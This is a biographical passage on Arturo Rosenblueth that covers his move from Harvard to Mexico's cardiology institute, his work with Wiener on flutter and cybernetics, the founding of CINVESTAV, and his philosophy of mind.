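The first objection has a fairly good answer. An observer can move the goal and see whether the object follows it, which a torpedo will do and a clock won't. The second is harder to answer because such a test cannot show what it is like to have a purpose in mind, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had chosen a method that leaves this out.

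### The departure from Harvard

Cannon gave notice in 1941 that he would soon retire. According to Guzik Glantz, many people thought Cannon wanted Rosenblueth to succeed him, but Rosenblueth was not among the candidates. Harvard then told him that his contract would end in 1944.

Del Pozo's explanation is that the new head of the department wanted to bring his own staff. Guzik Glantz, who read Cannon's correspondence with colleagues, gives other reasons as well: Rosenblueth was a Mexican of Jewish descent at a time of strong antisemitism, his blunt manner had made him enemies, and the school may have had enough of Cannon's program after 35 years.

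The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because they explain different decisions. A new head's wish for his own people would explain why Harvard did not renew the appointment, but not why the school had not considered Rosenblueth for the headship. Prejudice may well have played a part in the second decision, though Guzik Glantz offers it as a "perhaps," and a school that wanted a change of direction had reason enough to avoid Cannon's closest collaborator.

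Rosenblueth had other offers in the United States, including one to study infantile paralysis in Philadelphia. Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist who had heard his 1942 talk, invited him to the University of Illinois, but he would have had to become an American citizen. Del Pozo says state law required this of professors, while Guzik Glantz says the project had government money and partly military aims. Both say he was unwilling to change his nationality.

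The cardiologist Ignacio Chávez had meanwhile asked Rosenblueth to head physiology and pharmacology at the National Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City, which had not yet opened. Del Pozo, who had gone home in 1943 and had been urging him to return, wrote that Chávez offered working conditions and funds previously unknown in Mexico. Rosenblueth accepted after asking Chávez to arrange for Cannon and Wiener to come and do research there.

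### Three rooms in the basement

The institute opened on April 18, 1944, with some 400 guests, a demonstration in which the staff revived a cat, and a mural by Diego Rivera for which Rosenblueth had advised on the anatomy. The architect's plans showed a spacious physiology laboratory on the second floor, but Rosenblueth got three small rooms in the basement, which he and Juan García Ramos, a young army doctor, fitted out themselves. Harvard Medical School donated the first apparatus, and the two men found more equipment in old storerooms and fetched it by motorcycle.

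Staff were as scarce as equipment. Guzik Glantz says that only Izquierdo and Rosenblueth had posts in Mexico that let them do physiological research full time, so most of the others divided their days between the laboratory, teaching and patients. Jesús Alanís offered to work for nothing. Even so, the first papers from the new laboratory appeared in 1944.

Chávez then obtained a gift of $80,000 from Manuel Suárez for a separate building, which was named after Suárez. At the 1946 exchange rate this was 388,000 pesos, or about 100,000 days' pay at the minimum wage. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $18,000 to equip the building. Between 1945 and 1955 the foundation provided $103,000 in all for equipment, research and training, probably including the $18,000. Pharmacology became a separate laboratory under Rafael Méndez, a Spanish exile and an old friend of Rosenblueth's.

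Sources give two dates for the department's founding because of the move. Guarner-Lans and López-Marure (2020), in *Historical review of the Department of Physiology on the 75th anniversary*, say that Rosenblueth founded it in 1947, in the Suárez building. Other accounts date it to 1944, when he began work in the basement. For his career, 1944 is the better date, since by 1947 he had been publishing from the institute for three years.

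### Cannon's last visit

Cannon came in 1945 and stayed in the Rosenblueths' apartment at the institute. He wanted experiments for a book on what he called the law of denervation, the increased sensitivity of denervated organs and nerve cells, which he and Rosenblueth had relied on for years to detect sympathin. After some happy weeks Cannon fell ill, having stopped a treatment he found hard to bear. Chávez looked after him in the hospital, and Cannon then went home to Boston. He died soon afterward, on October 1.

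Cannon had asked Rosenblueth to finish *The Supersensitivity of Denervated Structures* if he could not, and the book appeared in 1949 under both names. Rosenblueth left eleven of Cannon's chapters as they were, completed five and wrote six himself.

Rosenblueth and Wiener published *The Role of Models in Science* (1945) in the month Cannon died. They argued that no substantial part of the world is simple enough to understand as it stands, so scientists replace it with something simpler that has a similar structure. The replacement may be formal, such as a set of equations, or material, such as an animal that stands in for a patient. A model that left nothing out would be as hard to understand as the original. They illustrated this with a joke that Today in Science History includes among its quotations: "The best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat." It improves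 on a version in the 1943 paper, where the ultimate model of a cat was simply another cat.

Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, ranks the article among the first in which scientists deliberately explained how and why they use models. Philosophers took little notice, and Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, lists it among works that the mainstream literature has neglected.

### Impulses circling in heart muscle

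Wiener spent about ten weeks at the institute in the summer of 1945, where he and Rosenblueth built a formal model of how an impulse travels through a network of connected cells. Heart muscle seemed an easier place to begin than the brain because its fibers join directly, without synapses, and it was also a suitable subject for a heart hospital.

Their 1946 paper dealt with flutter and fibrillation. In flutter, the atria, the heart's upper chambers, beat very fast but regularly, while in fibrillation the activity is disorderly. They treated flutter as an impulse circling an obstacle, such as the opening of a large vein, and fibrillation as a problem in the statistics of random networks of fibers.

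Whether an impulse can keep circling depends on the refractory period, the short time after an impulse during which the muscle cannot respond again. A moving impulse therefore has a stretch of unexcitable muscle behind it. The length of this stretch is the wavelength:

wavelength = conduction speed × refractory period

The impulse keeps circulating only if the path around the obstacle is longer than the wavelength. Otherwise it reaches tissue that has not yet recovered from its last pass, and it stops. It must also start in one direction only, because two impulses going opposite ways would meet on the far side and stop each other.

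As an illustration, if the impulse travels at 50 centimeters per second and the refractory period is 0.16 seconds, the wavelength is 50 × 0.16 = 8 centimeters. On a 10-centimeter path, the impulse returns to its starting point after 0.2 seconds. The muscle there recovered 0.04 seconds earlier, so the impulse goes round again, 300 times a minute. On a 6-centimeter path, it returns after 0.12 seconds, while the muscle is still refractory, and stops. But if conduction slows to 30 centimeters per second, the wavelength falls to 4.8 centimeters and the 6-centimeter path can also sustain the impulse. A shorter refractory period would have a similar effect.

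Guadalajara Boo (2012), in *Dr. Arturo Rosenblueth Stearns (1900-1970) en el Instituto Nacional de Cardiología*, traces the idea of a circling impulse through earlier work on jellyfish in 1908, rings of fish and turtle heart muscle in 1914, and the atria of dogs in 1921. Rosenblueth and Wiener stated the conditions for it mathematically. In 1947 Rosenblueth and García Ramos then produced flutter in dogs by crushing a patch of atrium near the inferior vena cava, the large vein from the lower body, and stimulating the muscle with trains of shocks. The flutter continued after the shocks stopped. Other laboratories adopted the method for testing drugs.

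Myron Prinzmetal, an American cardiologist, disagreed. When he put a crystal of the poison aconitine on the atrium, a single spot fired rapidly and produced a rhythm that looked like flutter. In a 1953 symposium in the journal *Circulation*, he called the crushed atrium artificial and said that high-speed film showed no circling. Rosenblueth answered that his experiments left no doubt about flutter in human beings. That claim was too strong, since the experiments were on dogs and two other participants, Louis Katz and Alfred Pick, concluded that the mechanism was still unclear.

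In 1965 Rafael Méndez and his colleagues produced both rhythms in the same dog's heart, applying the aconitine to a part of the atrium they had isolated from the rest. Potassium stopped the aconitine rhythm but not the circling one, which showed that they were two different disorders. Guadalajara Boo regards this as conclusive proof that Rosenblueth was right, but it didn't establish which disorder patients with flutter had. Recordings from inside patients' hearts, published by Paul Puech in 1970, supplied better evidence for circling, and three-dimensional maps confirmed it in the 1990s. Doctors can now treat flutter by destroying a small piece of tissue in the circuit. Guadalajara Boo credits Rosenblueth's experiments with all the modern methods of diagnosis and treatment, which is unfair to the people who had shown circling impulses before him.

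### The book with Wiener

Wiener returned in the summer of 1946 to test the 1943 feedback idea on an animal. He and Rosenblueth detached a cat's thigh muscle at one end, fixed it to a lever and loaded it until a tap set off clonus, a rhythmic series of contractions. They regarded this as the same kind of oscillation as the steering engine's wild swinging. They used engineers' methods to calculate a frequency of 13.9 contractions per second from how single impulses passed through each part of the loop between spinal cord and muscle. The observed frequencies ranged from 7 to 30 per second, but most were between 12 and 17.

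Wiener called the agreement excellent. It suggests that the loop itself sets the rhythm, especially since changing the load made less difference than they had expected. However, a single predicted value in the middle of such a wide range is not a severe test, and the calculation assumed that the system responds to the logarithm of the number of impulses. Both men thought the work too hurried to publish, and they began repeating it in 1947.

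That year, while Rosenblueth was busy with the new building, Wiener wrote most of *Cybernetics* at the institute. He dedicated the book to Rosenblueth and described it in the first sentence as the outcome of a program the two had undertaken jointly. Wiener did not build the first computer, although Guadalajara Boo claims that their collaboration led him to do so. He had sent a memorandum on computer design to the engineer Vannevar Bush in 1940, but other people built the machines.

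The two also planned a joint book but never finished it. What remains is a set of mathematical notes scribbled on sheets of all sizes, which Guzik Glantz found in Wiener's papers at MIT. She gives three reasons they didn't finish, two of them from Wiener's autobiography. One is that Wiener had his best ideas in the morning, while Rosenblueth got going in the afternoon and worked into the night. Another is that Wiener thought they had enough data to start writing, but Rosenblueth wanted more experiments.

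The third reason is money. In 1947 Wiener described a five-year plan in which he would spend six months in Mexico every other year and Rosenblueth would spend six months at MIT in the years between. But the Rockefeller Foundation paid only for Wiener's travel because, according to its archives, it wanted Rosenblueth to stay in Mexico. By 1952 Wiener and Rosenblueth had used about $10,000 of the $27,000 available, and they and the foundation agreed to stop. The disagreement over data probably did the most damage, since a shortage of funds cannot explain why so much of the grant was unspent.

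The best known of Rosenblueth and Wiener's other joint papers is a statistical analysis of how impulses cross synapses, which they published in 1949 with García Ramos and the young logician Walter Pitts.

### The researchers he trained

Rosenblueth's laboratory trained many of the physiologists who later worked in Mexico, among them García Ramos, Alanís, Ramón Álvarez-Buylla, Pablo Rudomín, David Erlij and Jorge Aceves. Others made careers abroad, including Ricardo Miledi at University College London and Rafael Rubio at the University of Virginia. Guarner-Lans and López-Marure count eight people from the institute among the 19 founders of the Mexican Society of Physiological Sciences, six of them from Rosenblueth's department.

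The trainees' most important discovery for medicine was probably the 1958 recording, in dogs, of electrical activity in the bundle of His, the fibers that carry the heartbeat from the atria to the ventricles. Guzik Glantz credits Hugo González Serratos with it, and Guadalajara Boo credits Alanís. González Serratos and Alanís were co-authors, along with Enrique López. Doctors later made the same recording in patients to find where an abnormal rhythm begins.

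Guillermo Pilar, an Argentine, went from Rosenblueth's laboratory to John Eccles's in Australia. Guzik Glantz also repeats Pilar's suggestion that Eccles learned Rosenblueth's methods from him and so came to accept part of the chemical theory. The dates make this unlikely, because Eccles changed his mind in 1951 and the papers by Pilar and Rosenblueth in Monnier's bibliography date from 1961 and 1962.

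## Founding and directing CINVESTAV, his views on science, and his honors

By 1959 Rosenblueth had run the physiology laboratory at the National Institute of Cardiology for fifteen years. The laboratory had trained many physiologists, but a heart hospital could hardly train researchers in mathematics, physics or engineering. Most Mexicans who wanted to do research in those fields still had to study abroad.

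Rosenblueth and his friends had been talking for some time about Mexico's need for a public body whose only job was to promote research and train researchers. Guzik Glantz describes evenings in the Rosenblueths' apartment at the institute, where scientists and people involved in education policy argued about Mexican science over drinks and cigarettes, with Rosenblueth at the piano. According to her, the apartment was one of the places where people worked out the idea for what became CONACYT, Mexico's national science council.

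### From a graduate school to a research center

The National Polytechnic Institute, a large public institution in Mexico City that trained engineers and technicians, wanted a graduate school. The engineer Manuel Cerrillo finished a draft plan for it on October 2, 1959, but declined to direct the school. Eugenio Méndez Docurro, the head of the Polytechnic, then had two candidates, Rosenblueth and his close friend Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, the physicist who had brought Wiener to the Harvard seminar. Méndez Docurro offered the post to Rosenblueth, who took several months to decide.

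Rosenblueth accepted only after replacing Cerrillo's plan with one that made research the school's main purpose. Students would learn by doing experiments and working more independently of teachers. He also made good salaries for researchers and autonomy from the Polytechnic conditions of his acceptance. Both conditions fit his experience. He had lost a research post because of a change of officials and had run a laboratory where most of the staff had other jobs.

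Rosenblueth took office in November 1960, according to *Arturo Rosenblueth y el desarrollo de la ciencia en México*, a tribute by Massieu, the biochemist who succeeded him. The government did not publish the founding decree until May 6, 1961, so for about six months he directed a center that did not legally exist. Its purpose was to train researchers, specialized teachers and experts in scientific and technical fields, and to solve technological problems. The publication date and the purpose both appear in the decree that replaced the original, *Decreto por el que el Centro de Investigación y de Estudios Avanzados* (1982), in the government gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación.

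The 1982 decree kept the center's status as a decentralized public body with its own legal personality and property. In practice, the director asks the federal government for the center's yearly budget and can sign contracts on its behalf. The center's autonomy is limited because the head of the Polytechnic chairs the governing board, which approves the budget and the appointment of department heads. The decree also requires a new director to be under 60, which would have disqualified Rosenblueth, who had turned 60 the month before he took office.

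### Three departments instead of five divisions

Méndez Docurro took President Adolfo López Mateos a plan for a center with five divisions: physics and mathematics, engineering, biology, medicine, and social sciences. The center opened with three departments. Rosenblueth headed physiology and José Adem headed mathematics, while physics had no head for a time. Biochemistry and electrical engineering followed in 1962, and organic chemistry, genetics and cell biology came later.

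Guzik Glantz attributes the smaller beginning to tensions inside the Polytechnic and Rosenblueth's limited resources. His own plan may also have contributed, since teaching students through research required staff who were already researchers, and Mexico had few of them. Several of the first physiologists, including Juan García Ramos, Pablo Rudomín, David Erlij and Jorge Aceves, came from the group he had built at the cardiology institute.

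Government funding didn't cover everything Rosenblueth wanted to do, so he raised more from the Rockefeller and Ford foundations. His old friend Albert Grass, the instrument maker from Harvard, contributed through the Grass Foundation so that foreign students could train at CINVESTAV. Rosenblueth himself had needed an American foundation's support to train outside Mexico thirty years earlier.

Building the center and running it day to day took up much of his time. Guzik Glantz says that his research slowed but did not stop, and the available counts suggest that it slowed a great deal. At Harvard he published 91 papers, or six or seven a year. From 1944 to 1959, Guzik Glantz counts 18 papers he wrote alone, nine with García Ramos and nearly twenty with others, besides those with Cannon and Wiener. Massieu puts his lifetime total at more than 150. If it was close to 150, he published at most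 a dozen or so in the 1960s. He also wrote essays honoring Cannon, Santiago Ramón y Cajal, Diego Rivera and others.

CINVESTAV now has 28 research departments on nine campuses, according to the Polytechnic's (IPN) *Centres and Campuses for Postgraduate studies*, which credits the center's success to the high academic standards Rosenblueth set. Guzik Glantz, writing about half a century after the founding, ranked it second in Mexico for scientific output and the training of researchers, though she gave no figures. Recruiting students is still a concern, and one aim of the center's official plan, the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Programa Institucional del CINVESTAV 2025-2030* (2025), is to attract new graduate students and keep them until they finish.

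### Science in Mexico

In 1960, Rosenblueth explained what he wanted from the center. He said that twenty years earlier, Mexican science had been mainly erudition, with few, though honorable, exceptions. Scientists trained in libraries and compiled work from other countries. Original studies were scarce and mostly weak, and Mexico's contribution to world science was "practically nil."

Rosenblueth thought Mexico had plenty of able people but lacked teachers who could introduce them to research. The vast majority of Mexican researchers had done their advanced study abroad, as he had, and he wanted to end this dependence as soon as possible and gain what he called intellectual freedom. He wouldn't settle for a school that only gave advanced courses, because a center that trained researchers would also produce the next generation of teachers.

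Massieu adds that Rosenblueth considered basic research the foundation of everything else, including the useful applications of science. But he accepted that CINVESTAV should also train technicians and solve specific practical problems, as the decree required. His student Enrique López recalled in *Arturo Rosenblueth su mensaje* that Rosenblueth wanted the work of Mexican graduates to equal the best in the world. Massieu remembered that he did not excuse badly planned experiments or weak arguments.

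### "The cat is always right"

Rosenblueth's motto for his laboratory was that only the cat was always right. He explained it in a 1969 lecture in Buenos Aires, which the Revista de la Universidad de México printed after his death. The "cat" was whatever animal he was using, and he chose the word because he had used cats most. He said that an experimenter observes the animal, proposes an abstract law or theory, and compares it with the facts. If a fact contradicts the theory, however beautiful, the experimenter drops the theory and looks for another that fits the facts.

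López took the motto to mean that a scientist should approach the animal without preconceived ideas. This goes further than Rosenblueth did. In the lecture he argued that scientific theories come from retroduction, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce's term for looking for a theory to account for data one already has. His example was Gregor Mendel, who crossed varieties of a plant and found regularities in the offspring. Mendel then supposed that characters are inherited independently, that one of each pair can dominate the other, and that the pair separates when germ cells form. Nobody could have found these ideas in the results alone, so Mendel had to devise ideas from which the results would follow. On this view, the scientist has to bring ideas to the experiment, and the results from the cat only determine which ones to keep.

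The lecture also repeats an argument about causes that Rosenblueth and Wiener had made in 1950. No one can repeat an experiment exactly, because some conditions will always have changed. If the whole past rigidly determines the whole future, the only cause of any result is everything that came before it, and the word "cause" is of no use to an experimenter. The word becomes useful when causes have degrees, because the experimenter can then change one condition and use statistics to estimate how much the result depends on it. Rosenblueth concluded that probability had made it possible to study causes by experiment, rather than driving them out of science, as people often said of quantum physics.

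Rosenblueth did not always give up a theory as readily as the motto requires. Guzik Glantz says that Rosenblueth's 1950 monograph on nerve transmission presented new evidence for the theory of two sympathins. By then, the work of von Euler and Ahlquist had already made a fairly strong case against that theory.

He treated these subjects most fully in a series of lectures at El Colegio Nacional, a public body of leading scholars and artists who give lectures open to anyone. García Ramos organized the notes after his death, and La Prensa Médica Mexicana and CINVESTAV published them in 1971 as *El método científico*. Guzik Glantz reports that the book was approaching its twentieth edition.

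### *Mind and Brain*

The same lectures were the basis of Rosenblueth's last book, which appeared in English and Spanish a few months before he died. Rosenblueth (1970), in *Mind and Brain*, held that scientists are better placed than philosophers to do the philosophy of science because they have a surer grasp of its concepts and methods. The book is mostly about a narrower subject, how the mind is related to the brain. The Buenos Aires lecture summarizes the argument, which begins with how anyone comes to know about the material world:

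1. The only events a person perceives directly are his or her own mental events, such as sensations and thoughts.
2. Everything else reaches the person through the nerves. An object or event acts on the sense organs, which send coded impulses to the brain, and some of the resulting brain activity is accompanied by a sensation.
3. The code preserves the relations among the parts of the original event, which Rosenblueth called its structure, and nothing else.
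4. People can therefore know the structure of the material world, but qualities such as color and musical pitch belong to their sensations.

He illustrated this with a symphony. The instruments set the air vibrating, the vibrations stimulate receptors in the inner ear, and the receptors start impulses in the auditory nerve. The impulses do not physically resemble a violin, but the relations among the sounds are preserved at each step, and the listener hears the music. The information can still be incomplete. Two mixtures of colored light may look identical although they contain different wavelengths, and the observer needs a prism to tell them apart.

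Rosenblueth adopted the existence of a material world as a postulate because many sensations come and go regardless of what a person wants, and because other people in the same position report the same ones. He did not think he could prove that such a world exists, and he knew of no argument that would refute George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that only minds and their ideas exist.

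He then assumed that each mental event corresponds to one particular pattern of brain activity. In theory someone could compile a dictionary matching the two, but a reader who knew only the brain patterns could not work out from it what the experiences were like. He also held that the mind cannot act on the brain, because that would break the laws of physics. When someone decides to lift an arm, the brain activity that accompanies the decision starts the movement, and the decision as a mental event does not. In his view, the mental event and the brain activity are two aspects of one event. He called this position dualism, though he admitted that parts of it were monist, meaning that they treat mind and matter as one.

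The English philosopher P. F. Strawson reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, in an issue dated four days after Rosenblueth's death. He found it gracefully written but saw a difficulty in the claim about structure. Rosenblueth's evidence was the layout of nerves and sense organs, but if people know only the abstract structure of material things, they know only the abstract structure of nerves too. Strawson thought Rosenblueth probably meant a more modest and much older claim, which John Locke had made in the seventeenth century, that objects really have shape, motion and number but not color or taste.

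Strawson also doubted Rosenblueth's argument that the brain does not cause sensations because a cause must come before its effect, whereas a sensation occurs at the same time as the matching brain activity. But stubbing a toe comes before the pain, so this reasoning does not rule it out as the cause. Strawson pointed out that Rosenblueth could have granted this without giving up anything important in his physics.

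Strawson was more concerned with Rosenblueth's denial that the will moves the body. Rosenblueth said he could keep free will by defining a voluntary movement as one that a feeling of will precedes or accompanies. Strawson thought this would only confirm the fears of anyone worried about free will. He found a better answer in Rosenblueth's own account of the brain. If even a simple mental state involves billions of nerve cells, and a lifetime of experience has altered their connections, nobody could pick out the brain pattern for noticing that a friend is embarrassed. People will therefore keep explaining their actions by reasons and intentions. This is a good reason to keep these explanations, but it does not show that the will causes anything.

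Other reviewers had different complaints. In *Mind and Brain*, a short notice named after the book, J. M. B. praised the science as up to date but objected that Rosenblueth ignored what philosophers were then writing about mind and body. The American composer Rosenboom (1972), in *Rosenblueth and Halacy*, thought Rosenblueth became unscientific only in a chapter that rejects unconscious mental processes as "spurious ghosts or demons."

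Rosenboom's review also reports the closest the book comes to a statement about machines and minds. Rosenblueth held that the only difference between living and nonliving things is that nonliving things have no mental events, which would rule out a mind in any machine. In the 1969 lecture, he attributed conscious experience to some animals, especially mammals and the more highly evolved birds, because they behave like people. Rosenboom objected that Rosenblueth seemed to deny minds to nonliving things only because they do not behave as if they felt pleasure or pain. A machine that did behave that way would have been a hard case for Rosenblueth, especially since he had argued in 1943 that one scheme could classify the behavior of both animals and machines. But that scheme left out inner experience, so he could hold both views without contradicting himself.

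### The physiological society

While still at the cardiology institute, Rosenblueth had helped start the Mexican Society of Physiological Sciences with José Joaquín Izquierdo and Efrén del Pozo. All three had worked in Cannon's laboratory, and they rarely agreed. The society held its first congress on January 23–25, 1958, and made Rosenblueth president, del Pozo secretary and Izquierdo treasurer. Fernando Ocaranza, who had taught Rosenblueth physiology forty years earlier, took part in the opening session. A year later the society had 30 members.

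Rosenblueth quarreled with his colleagues in 1961. Guzik Glantz connects the dispute with the society's rapid growth but does not explain what it was about. Rosenblueth remained president that year but did not present a paper at the congress. He left in 1962, and Del Pozo took over. Rosenblueth returned to give a lecture in 1965 and attended his last congress in 1967. The curriculum vitae in the memorial issue of the Revista de la Universidad de México omits the society, but it lists a Walter B. Cannon physiology society in Mexico with the date 1960.

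### Honors

Apart from the Guggenheim fellowship and the Nobel nomination, Rosenblueth received most of his honors in Mexico. He became a member of El Colegio Nacional on October 6, 1947. Guzik Glantz gives 1946, which may be an error or refer to an earlier invitation. She also reports that he won the National Science Prize in the natural sciences in 1966 for his career as a whole.

The record of his honorary degrees is inconsistent. The University of Sonora awarded him an honorary doctorate at a meeting of its council on January 16, 1963. His curriculum vitae doesn't list that doctorate, but it does list one from the University of Yucatán in the same year. He may have received both, or the compiler may have written down the wrong university. The Catholic University of Chile made him an honorary member of its faculty of medicine and biological sciences in 1969. The curriculum vitae lists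 this under degrees, although it was not one.

Rosenblueth died in Mexico City on September 20, 1970. In January 1974 the authorities moved his remains to the Rotunda of Illustrious Men, in the city's Dolores cemetery, on the same day as those of the archaeologist Alfonso Caso and the blood specialist Ignacio González Guzmán, fellow members of El Colegio Nacional. The ceremony was probably on January 4, the date in the printed title of the speech the astronomer Guillermo Haro gave there, though Guzik Glantz gives January 7. The Arturo Rosenblueth Foundation, which supports science and technology, began work on August 2, 1978.
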